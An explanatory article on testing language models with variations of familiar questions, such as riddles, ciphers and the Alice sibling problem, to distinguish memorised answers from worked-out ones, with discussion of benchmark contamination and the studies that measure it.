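# Testing language models with variations of familiar questions: how to tell a memorised answer from a worked-out one

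## What a right answer to a familiar question shows

Testing with variations is a way to find out how a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, arrives at its answers. In an old riddle, a cowboy comes into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. How can that be? The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, since Monday is three days after Friday, and the horse is irrelevant. A model that still brings up the horse has very probably given the answer to the old riddle. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), by Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, uses this pair as an illustration and reports tests of nine models on thirty such pairs.

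The general idea behind such tests is to find out whether a model can think a situation through by showing it changed versions of scenarios in its training data. The original is the familiar form of the question, and a variation is a changed form.

A tester learns very little from a right answer to the original riddle alone. Riddles circulate with their solutions, often with an explanation of the trick. If a model replies that Friday is the horse's name, it may have worked out that the word has two readings, or it may have reproduced the line that usually follows the riddle. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that accuracy on known riddles cannot distinguish between the two.

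### Language models, training data and benchmarks

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set through training. They run the model over an enormous body of text, called the training data, compare each prediction with the token that follows, and change the numbers slightly so that the model gives that token a higher probability.

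For most models, nobody outside the company knows what the training data contains. One exception is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe and release all of its data in *Olmo 3*. The models first train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and scientific PDFs. A second stage adds 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a shorter third stage gets the models used to long documents. Post-training then uses worked example answers, pairs of a better and a worse answer, and problems whose solutions a program can check. A well-known test question can enter the training data at any of these stages.

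Training adjusts a model according to whether its predictions are good, regardless of how it reached them. If a riddle appears on hundreds of web pages with the same solution, storing that solution is enough to predict it. Storing answers isn't enough for adding five-digit numbers, because there are billions of possible pairs and a general method of adding predicts better than any list. So it seems reasonable to expect a trained model to contain both stored answers and general methods, and the tester wants to know which the model used for a given question.

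Developers and outside researchers measure models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, scored by the share of answers a model gets right. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), an account of a workshop on measuring AI, compares benchmarks with tests for students. A good test distinguishes a student who understands the concepts from one who has memorised the answers, whereas current benchmarks check only whether the answers are right. The score is even less informative if the questions or their answers were in the training data, which researchers call contamination.

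### A contaminated benchmark: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, and companies long quoted their scores on it when they announced new models. Each task starts from a real bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests check the result. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others passed before and should still pass. The problem is that the projects, the human fixes and the discussions around them are all public.

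OpenAI put the set together in 2024 and gave it up in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why. For every task, the company had its model GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns, varying its approach, to see how much of the task they could reproduce. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification code, reproduced details of the description and the repair word for word, including the line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the relevant file. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one sentence, returned the exact repair. All the models showed this kind of recall for at least some tasks. OpenAI compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise them, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

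In this probe, GPT-5 could see the official repair while it asked questions, so it could have passed on hints. OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), a follow-up, is designed so that the repair cannot leak. Human experts split each task description into pieces and reveal them round by round, from broad to specific, to a model that has no access to the code, the repair or the tests. The model's recall is then given one of four grades: nothing useful, the names of the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, or actual lines from the repair or the tests.

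Recall shows that the text was in the training data, but not whether recall also produced the scores. A separate OpenAI finding helps to answer that. Of the 500 tasks, engineers re-examined 138 that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. Some tests demand a function name that the task description never mentions, which a model could remember but would seldom arrive at through skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description does not ask for, and in its written reasoning the model placed that parameter in roughly the right later version of the software.

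OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination with its probe. It later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken too, so a test with little contamination can still be flawed.

Testers can detect a memorised software repair because repairs are long and peculiar. If a model reproduces one exactly without seeing the code, the match can't be a coincidence. A model could have either recalled or worked out a short answer such as "The horse's name is Friday", so the tester has to change the question to tell which.

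### In distribution and out of distribution

In statistics, a distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs. Researchers call a question "in distribution" if the sources of the training data would readily supply one like it, and "out of distribution" if it differs from the training data in a way that matters for the answer.

The last clause matters most. The riddle in which the cowboy leaves on Monday differs from the familiar one by a single word, but that word changes the answer. Giving the cowboy a name and the town a saloon would change more of the wording and leave the answer the same. Being out of distribution is also a matter of degree, because nearly every new question shares its vocabulary, grammar and most of its facts with something in the training data.

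A researcher can be sure that an input is new to a model if she controls everything the model has seen. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this by training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, in which typing errors should almost never occur. The researchers then put errors into the test stories, one per affected word, without changing the word's length. These errors are new to the model, and because it reads letter by letter, they don't change how the text is split into tokens. However, the conclusion is about a toy model, and the paper calls true out-of-distribution data hard to define for models with massive training sets.

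For the models that people use, the most obvious obstacle is secrecy about training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies each year on how much they disclose, lists training data among the subjects on which they are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index also added companies and criteria that year, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even if companies disclosed everything, the data cover so much of the web that they may include a close variant of any question a tester can think up. Newly written variations may also enter later training data once they are published. The Monday cowboy riddle, for example, is now in a public paper along with thirty other altered riddles and their answers.

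Open training data can at least be searched. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes an answer from one of the earlier Olmo models and finds which passages of that answer occur word for word in the training data, some 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the longest match for any passage is next to where the passage itself would go. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to process an average answer.

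In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an Olmo model correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One line of its solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10, appeared verbatim in the post-training data. This match doesn't show that the model recited the solution, since anyone who solves the problem might write that line. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer.

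Word-for-word search also misses content that has been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this problem when it tested *OLMoTrace* on program code with renamed variables. *OLMoTrace* did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a percentage measure of how high the true source ranked, because every changed name breaks the match.

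A search by meaning finds far more. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, converted texts into lists of numbers that lie close together when the content is similar. For each benchmark question, they retrieved the nearest items in Olmo 3's data and had another model judge whether these posed the same task or a broader one that includes it. They searched all of the post-training data but only 1% of the pretraining data, and still found equivalents for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for every one of the short Python exercises in MBPP. About half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared verbatim in one of the post-training sets, an error that the Olmo team has since corrected. Developers filter their data for test questions, but no single published filter that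 Spiesberger and colleagues tested removed more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates.

They chose MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form, for an experiment because they had found no duplicates of it. They reworded half of its questions and mixed the reworded versions into further training at a rate of 4 per 10,000 examples for each question, their estimate of the natural rate. On the other half, which had no duplicates in the mix, accuracy ended 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training in three models, though for Olmo 3 part of the gap arose because accuracy fell in the clean run. Training on similar questions can therefore improve a model's accuracy on a question that is not in the data, so knowing that the model has never seen a question is less reassuring than it may seem.

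Spiesberger and colleagues also raise an objection to these concerns. Developers may simply aim to include every common task in the training data, and the resulting model could be very useful even if it generalised poorly. They accept the point, but reply that even perfect interpolation between known cases may not, in practice, let a model handle cases outside them. For a tester, the objection mainly affects which tasks to test, since common ones will become less and less informative.

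A test by variation can work without proof that a question is new, as long as the original is far more common in the training data than the variation and the two have different right answers. A model that answers from memory of the original will then give a different reply from one that attends to the changed question, whatever else the data contains.

### Why the variation carries the evidence

The reasoning behind the test is a comparison of likelihoods, and a calculation with invented numbers makes it exact. Imagine two models. The solver works its answer out from the question as it stands. The reciter returns the answer that went with the nearest familiar question. A tester has one of them at the other end of a line and wants to know which. The rule for updating is

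odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result from a solver ÷ probability of the result from a reciter).

Suppose a model that memorised the answer and a model that works it out would each get the original question right 95% of the time. A right answer then multiplies the odds that the model memorised it by 0.95 ÷ 0.95, which is 1, so the odds don't change. A wrong answer doesn't change them either, because 0.05 ÷ 0.05 is also 1. The odds would stay the same even after a thousand familiar questions of the same sort.

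Suppose a model that works out its answers (a solver) gets the variation right 90% of the time, and one that recites memorised answers (a reciter) gets it right 10% of the time. One right answer then multiplies the odds that the model is a solver by 9. Even odds become 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%, and a sceptic who started at 9 to 1 for the reciter moves to even odds. A wrong answer divides the odds by 9, because 0.10 ÷ 0.90 is one ninth. Starting from even odds, two right answers would give 81 to 1, but only if the second variation is an independent test. If the first variation happened to be in a reciter's training data, similar variations may well have been there too.

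The strength of the evidence depends on both percentages. If the question allows only two answers, a reciter that guesses is right half the time, and a success multiplies the odds by only 1.8. A success is also weak evidence if the variation itself is in the training data. If the variation is so hard or so badly worded that the solver manages only 30%, against the reciter's 10%, a success still triples the odds, but a failure (0.70 ÷ 0.90) lowers them by less than a quarter. Low scores on difficult variations can therefore look like stronger evidence of recitation than they are.

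Testers should also record which wrong answer the model gave, because marking every error simply as "wrong" discards evidence about whether the model is a solver or a reciter. Suppose the solver errs 10% of the time, giving the original question's answer 2% of the time and other wrong answers 8%, while the reciter errs 90% of the time, split 85% and 5%. The original question's answer then favours the reciter by more than 42 to 1, while any other wrong answer slightly favours the solver, by 8 to 5.

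*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) measures memorisation using slightly altered logic puzzles. It also cites earlier studies in which scores fell on altered versions of popular benchmarks, and treats those falls as a possible sign of contamination. The same model may work out the answer to one question and recite the answer to the next, so the odds that it is reciting apply to the kind of question being tested, not to the model as a whole.

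### Four kinds of change

How much the solver's and the reciter's answers differ depends on what the tester changes. New numbers usually separate the two, but new names alone may not, because the old answer is still right. Changing a rule keeps the task recognisable but changes the answer. In base 9, for example, 7 and 5 make one nine and three, so the familiar sum 27 + 15 comes to 43. In the cowboy question, the change to Monday makes the known answer wrong. A misleading cue can produce a wrong answer from the reciter even when the question is new to it, if a conspicuous detail, such as a short distance, usually goes with one answer. The examples in the table are simple illustrations, and the replies are those of the two imaginary models.

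| Kind of change | Example | Solver | Reciter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5" becomes "Tomasz has 31 stamps and gives away 8" | 23 | 7, the result of the old sum; right only if the numbers stay the same |
| Rule | 27 + 15, with all numbers in base 9 | 43 | 42, the sum in ordinary numbers |
| Known answer made wrong | The cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday | Monday is three days after Friday | Friday is the horse's name |
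| Misleading cue | "The car wash is 100 metres away. Should I walk or drive there to get my car washed?" | Drive, because the car has to be there | Walk, because the distance is short |

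## Recalling, associating and working out: the ways a model reaches an answer

The solver and the reciter are simplifications, since a language model can reach an answer in at least five ways. One old puzzle is enough to tell them apart. If five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so the answer is five minutes. The tempting answer is 100, because the first half of the question uses the same number three times and 100 would repeat that pattern.

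### Five routes to an answer

In verbatim recall, the model continues a text it has stored. GPT-5.2 did this when it was given a fragment of one sentence and returned the exact software fix. A model that has stored the widget puzzle with its solution can produce the solution the same way.

In recall of a near match, a model gives a stored answer because the question closely resembles a stored one. For example, it may mention the horse in the cowboy riddle even when the cowboy leaves on Monday. A model answering this way would reply "five minutes" to any version of the widget puzzle.

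A solution pattern is a method that appeared with a certain type of question in training. For this puzzle, the pattern might be "the time stays the same", in which case the model copies the time from whichever version it is given.

An associated answer comes from words or numbers that often go together, whether or not the model has seen the question before. Here, the matching numbers suggest 100.

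A model using a general procedure starts from the relations in the question. It finds how long one machine takes to make one widget and multiplies that by the number of widgets each machine has to make.

The table gives the reply, in minutes, that each route would produce for four versions of the puzzle.

| Version | Verbatim recall | Near match | Solution pattern | Association | General procedure |
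|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual wording | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Five looms weave five scarves in five minutes. How long do 100 looms take for 100 scarves? | No stored text to continue | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Seven looms weave seven scarves in seven minutes. How long do 100 looms take for 100 scarves? | No stored text to continue | 5 | 7 | 100 | 7 |
| Seven looms weave seven scarves in seven minutes. How long do 100 looms take for 200 scarves? | No stored text to continue | 5 | 7 | 100 or 200 | 14 |

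A tester can distinguish verbatim recall from a near match by changing the wording. Changing the numbers distinguishes a near match from a solution pattern, and a solution pattern from an association, which still gives 100. Association and the general procedure already give different answers to the original puzzle. To distinguish the solution pattern from the general procedure, the tester has to change how the quantities relate, as in the last row, where each loom must weave two scarves.

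The boundaries between the five routes aren't sharp. A slightly richer pattern that allowed for the number of scarves per loom would also give 14, and the tester would need another variation, such as looms of different speeds, to distinguish it from a general method. A method can only be called general over the range of cases that somebody has tried. The routes describe what an answer depends on, and we shouldn't expect to find five corresponding parts inside the network.

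A model trained to predict the next word learns all five routes because its training data contains text that suits each one. Licences and famous speeches recur word for word, puzzles recur with small changes, and exercise sheets repeat a method with new numbers. In ordinary prose there is often nothing to recall or calculate, and the best guess at the next word comes from the topic, so "eucalyptus" becomes more likely after "koalas". Sums of long numbers suit a general procedure. The model can then use a route it learned from one kind of text on a different kind of question.

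According to *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models in ordinary training acquire content and the ability to manipulate it at the same time. The paper tries to separate the two by training models first on abstract, structured data without meaning, and only then on language, code or mathematics. The early phase made the later training more effective. This suggests that a model can learn some of its procedures from data that contains no useful answers to memorise.

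### When the routes disagree

A variation makes the routes favour different answers, and the result depends on how strongly each route favours its own. Log-odds are a convenient way to calculate this. The log-odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's. They are 0 when the two are equally likely, positive when the answer is more likely, and negative when it is less likely. They also suit language models, because a model's token probabilities come from scores, and the difference between two tokens' scores is exactly the log-odds between them.

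Take an altered riddle with only two possible replies, the old answer and the new one, and start from even odds. The numbers are invented. The familiar wording adds 4 in favour of the old answer, and the changed detail subtracts 2:

log-odds of the old answer = 4 − 2 = 2

probability of the old answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88

If the detail subtracts 5 instead, the log-odds are −1 and the probability falls to 1 ÷ (1 + e¹) = 0.27.

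Without the changed detail, the old answer would have had a probability of 0.98. So even the weaker detail had an effect, but a tester who looks only at the most likely reply would see the old answer and might conclude that the change had none. Repeated sampling would show the effect, with about nine old answers in ten for the weak detail and about three in ten for the strong one. Results can be erratic, perhaps because the two answers are almost equally likely when the detail subtracts about 4, so a trivial rewording can change which is more likely.

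The influences on a model's answer don't simply add up. The changed detail may have no effect until the model connects it with what the question asks, and then have a large one. Still, treating these influences as competing pulls leads to predictions that researchers have tested.

### Likely answers and common tasks

One prediction is that a model will make more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even in a task where likelihood is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived this from Bayes' rule. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises

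P(input | output) × P(output),

where the left factor measures how well the output fits the input and the right factor how common the output is in general. If a task has exactly one correct output, the fit should settle the matter. But a trained model estimates the fit imperfectly, so several outputs stay in the running, and the more common ones have an advantage. On a logarithmic scale the two factors add, like the pulls in the invented example.

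Simple ciphers make a good test because the decoding procedure is the same whether or not the message makes sense. In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet, and the reader shifts the letters back. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then had a smaller language model replace some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled all but the first and last words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

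GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. Its errors tended towards ordinary language. In one message, it decoded the name "Annathon" as "Annabeth" and "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users". Simply shifting letters would not favour "Annabeth" over "Annathon".

The models also did better on more common tasks. Shifting letters by 13 places is a popular way to hide spoilers in online forums, and is about 60 times as common in web text as shifting them by two. GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 both did much better with a shift of 13, although it is no simpler. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It seems to have a way of solving the familiar formula that doesn't carry over to a similar one.

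McCoy and colleagues asked the models to answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning. They claim only that some cases are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used the ciphers again to study step-by-step reasoning, and predicted the pattern of errors each way of answering should produce. A model that applies the rule perfectly should score 100% at every shift. If it applies the rule but makes occasional mistakes, accuracy should fall as the number of places to shift grows. If it relies on memory of familiar ciphers, accuracy should peak at a shift of 13. If it favours likely text, it should score better on real words than on nonsense. The test items all had seven letters and two tokens, and ranged from words like "mariner" to strings like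 "xcbrouw".

GPT-4 showed every pattern except perfect accuracy. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew and rose again towards 25, as expected if it could also go forward one place instead of back 25. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, even though that is the longest route in either direction. It ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the necessary arithmetic. It was using a procedure imperfectly, with help from memory and from the likelihood of the answer.

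OpenAI's o1 was one of the early models trained specifically for extended reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested its September 2024 preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model no longer did much worse on rare tasks than on common ones. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

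Scores near 100% can also hide a difference between the familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing only words that begin with "i", o1 did noticeably better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote far more reasoning for the second-letter acronyms than for the ordinary ones, despite almost equal accuracy. The length of the reasoning is a useful measurement when accuracy is close to 100%. These results come from one preview model from 2024, and newer reasoning models may well have narrowed the gap further.

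### Words that colour an answer

Association is easiest to see when a question has no right answer. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage, meaning that a word in the prompt influences a part of the reply it is irrelevant to. This can also happen when the word is used figuratively. When a prompt said that a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and stayed at home the next day with an injury, GPT-4o wrote that she had injured her ankle.

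To measure the effect, Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts, each with a control. For example, "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" has the control "His favorite food is". They collected ten replies at each of several randomness settings and used automatic measures of how close the replies were in meaning to a word from the full prompt, in this example "koalas". The Leak-Rate is the percentage of pairs in which the reply to the full prompt is closer to that word than the reply to the control is, with ties counting half. A model with no leakage would score 50%, but the 13 models scored between 61% and 86%, depending on the model and the measure.

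The automatic measures seem to overstate leakage somewhat. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study judged replies from the largest Llama 3 model, and their ratings gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, against 71% to 77% from the automatic measures. One cause, noted in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025), is that a reply can count as a leak even when it repeats a word from the prompt only to refer back to it.

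Llama models trained further to follow instructions leaked more than those without this training. Gonen and colleagues suspect that the training favours specific replies over bland ones, and an association is an easy way to be specific. If they are right, making a model more helpful can also make it more likely to answer by association.

The mere presence of a word can influence a model's answer, even when the word has no bearing on the question. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* by giving the preference to somebody else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Henry's preference is not evidence of what Michael eats, yet all nine models in the study still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same man. Reasonable guessing therefore doesn't fully explain the replies, even if a man who likes yellow is perhaps a little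 more likely to drive a yellow bus.

Chen and colleagues also measured associations with gender in log-odds. They compared the probabilities that four models gave to words such as "She" and "He" after a sentence like "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" with the probabilities after a neutral sentence. On average, the log-odds shifted by 0.81 towards the stereotype. When the person only walked past the store, they still shifted by 0.66. A shift of 0.66 raises a probability from 50% to about 66%, so a single incidental word can have a large effect when no other cue favours a different answer.

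That condition limits what a tester can learn from leakage. Nothing in "He works as a" determines the job, so the association has no correct answer to override. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) offers some evidence that leakage depends on how open-ended the task is. Seven models had to keep a word secret while they wrote. The word influenced the themes of their stories enough for another model to detect it, but their short jokes did not reveal it. A question with a definite answer is a harder test of association. In the car wash question, for example, a tester can vary the distance while the need for the car stays the same.

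### Familiar sentence patterns

Grammar can also act as a cue. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a study of whether models link sentence patterns with topics.

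The researchers further trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's open models, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, always appeared in its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording vague so that only the pattern indicated which kind of fact should follow. They then changed the words, or put the pair of names into the pattern of a different kind of fact. The table shows the share of correct completions for the largest instruction-trained model, with examples from the pattern for countries.

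| Change to the words | Example, to be completed with the country | In the usual pattern for the fact | In another fact's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "... is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | "... is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "... is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
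| Random words | "... operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Changing the grammatical pattern cut accuracy to less than half of what it was with the unchanged wording, which shouldn't have happened if the model had only stored that Paris goes with France. Synonyms hardly reduced accuracy, though they should have if the model had stored the exact sentences. Antonyms left accuracy intact, so Shaib and colleagues conclude that the model was relying on the link between the grammatical pattern and the kind of fact.

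The antonyms are a weaker test than they appear, though, because two reversals can cancel out. To "lack a superficial detachment" from something comes close to being associated with it. Other examples, such as "Common ignorance suggests that ... rarely connects to", do reverse the sense. Random words are a better test of nonsense, and with them all three instruction-trained models were right only 13% to 24% of the time. Zewe goes beyond these results in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, writing that the models "often" answer correctly even when the question is complete nonsense. The pattern had a strong influence when the sentence was fluent, but much less when it wasn't.

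The study's evidence is less convincing for finished models whose training the researchers didn't control. They sorted combinations of question and template by whether the model got them right in the original wording, and treated the ones it got wrong as outside the familiar pattern. On a task of labelling short messages as positive, negative or neutral, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on the familiar group and 0.36 on the other after synonyms replaced words in the template. But any model would show some gap, because a model that has just answered a question correctly is likely to do so again after a small change. The researchers also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on this data, and they tested no reasoning models.

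### Tracing answers to training documents

All these studies infer how a model reached its answers from the answers themselves. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, started from the training data instead. They estimated how much each training document had raised or lowered the probability of a given answer. Measuring this exactly would require retraining the model without each document, which is infeasible for millions of documents. They therefore used influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing a document from how sensitive the model's parameters are to it. As a check, they removed the documents with the highest estimated influence from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

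Ruis and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion adjustable numbers. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. For each question, the researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the model's response and searched the top 500 for the answer.

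| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion | 30% | 0% |

This is what one would expect if the models recalled facts and worked out the mathematics. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the 5 million documents did contain answers to individual steps, but the documents with those answers had little influence. The influential documents often showed a method. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next.

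The 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data and may not include the ones that matter most for mathematics. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they found were clearly relevant and the method gave different results for control questions that looked mathematical but needed no reasoning. The study also left out the later training on example answers, and covered only types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. The researchers expect that models do retrieve a solution when a test question appears often enough in the training data.

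Of the five routes, the study separates recall from the others better than it separates a solution pattern from a general procedure. A model could learn either of those two from a web page that gives the formula for a slope. Both would produce the right slope for any ordinary pair of points, and they would differ only on a problem that looks like a slope question but needs something else.

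## The same problem in new words, names or numbers

Somebody who can solve the widget puzzle can also solve it with looms and scarves, because the method is the same. The simplest variation tests therefore reword a problem, or replace its names or numbers, without changing the method of solution. A model that works out its answers should be about as accurate on the variation as on the original, whereas a model that depends on having seen the original should do worse.

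When only the words or names have changed, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model worked it out, because a model that recognises the problem can still be right by repeating the memorised answer.

### The fall and the spread

Researchers measure the effect of a variation in two ways. The fall compares originals with variations:

fall = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the variations.

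A drop of five percentage points can mean different things at different levels of accuracy. Going from 95% to 90% doubles a model's errors, while going from 60% to 55% increases them by only an eighth. Some researchers therefore also report the ratio of the two error rates.

The spread compares versions of one problem with each other. The tester writes a template, which is the problem with blanks for the names or numbers, fills in the blanks in several ways, and asks each version many times:

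spread = accuracy on the best version − accuracy on the worst version.

A tester can calculate the spread without an original problem, so the measure works for newly invented problems too. It can also distinguish models with the same average. A model that always solves two of four versions and never solves the other two averages 50%, as does a model that solves every version half the time. The first has a spread of 100 points, while the second's spread approaches zero over many attempts.

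Small samples produce some spread by chance. If the steady model answers each of four versions 30 times, each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or about 9 points, and the best and worst of the four will differ by about 19 points on average. With 60 answers to each version, the gap would still average about 13 points.

### Alice in Wonderland

One of the best-known tests of this kind uses a problem that most children could solve. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does one of her brothers have? He has Alice's M sisters and Alice herself, so the answer is M + 1. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) test models on this problem with four sets of numbers. They released the problem in May 2024, and the 2026 journal version adds reasoning models.

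| Version | Wording | Right answer | Answer if the solver forgets Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice has 3 brothers and she also has 6 sisters | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | Alice has 2 sisters and she also has 4 brothers | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Alice has 4 sisters and she also has 1 brother | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Alice has 4 brothers and she also has 1 sister | 2 | 1 |

The researchers collected at least 30 answers from each model for every combination of version and prompt. One prompt simply asked for a solution, another asked the model to think carefully and check its work, and a third told it to give only the answer. Most models were right less than 40% of the time, and some were never right. With the prompts that allowed reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%.

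GPT-4's average hid a large difference between versions of the problem. The June 2023 model was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3, with 60 answers to each. This happened with all three prompts. GPT-4 is now a very old model, but the gap is too large to be luck.

Nezhurina and colleagues checked whether the models lacked some simpler skill by keeping the opening sentence and changing the question. "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" requires understanding families but no arithmetic. "How many siblings does Alice have?" requires adding N and M. "How many girls are there in total?" requires counting Alice as a girl, and the answer is M + 1, as in the original problem. Models that had nearly always failed the original did well on these control problems, and most of the spread disappeared. So the models could add and could tell that Alice was a girl,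 but they couldn't reliably switch to the brother's perspective and count Alice among his sisters.

On versions with low scores, the most common wrong answer was M, the number of sisters given in the question. A model that has never seen the problem can make this mistake by copying the number next to the word "sisters". The large spread therefore shows that GPT-4 had no reliable method for this type of problem, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 had memorised an answer.

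The spread is harder to interpret because the versions differ in the order in which they mention brothers and sisters as well as in their numbers, though Nezhurina and colleagues describe only the numbers as changing. Versions 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, and versions 2 and 3 the sisters. The versions on which GPT-4 did best and worst differ in both order and numbers, so a tester would have to use the same numbers in both orders to find out which mattered.

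The other detail is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. The program divides the tokens' scores by the temperature, so at 0.1, the value used here, all log-odds become ten times as large. If the answer depended on a single token, and the log-odds of the right one were 0.5 on one version and −0.5 on another, a model at a temperature of 1 would be right 62% of the time on the first version and 38% on the second. At 0.1, the log-odds would be 5 and −5, and the model would be right 99% of the time on the first and 1% on the second. A moderate difference between two versions can therefore look like the difference between always and never being right. This is only a rough picture, because a real answer runs to many tokens. Nezhurina and colleagues also report that other settings did not change the main pattern.

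The problem's later history illustrates how a variation loses its value once it is published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved all four versions almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. It then did badly on a closely related problem that the researchers had not yet published. In that problem, Alice has 3 sisters, her brother Bob has 6 brothers, and the model must say how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, because Bob and his 6 brothers are all her brothers. The researchers suspect that the original problem had got into the model's training data. To show that this could explain the results, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples made from the original template. It went from almost no right answers to almost perfect scores on most versions of the original, but still failed on the related problem.

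The experiment shows that training on a template can produce skill that doesn't extend to a closely related problem. It is less certain whether this happened to Claude, because the model was released only about a month after the problem was published, which left little time for the problem to enter its training.

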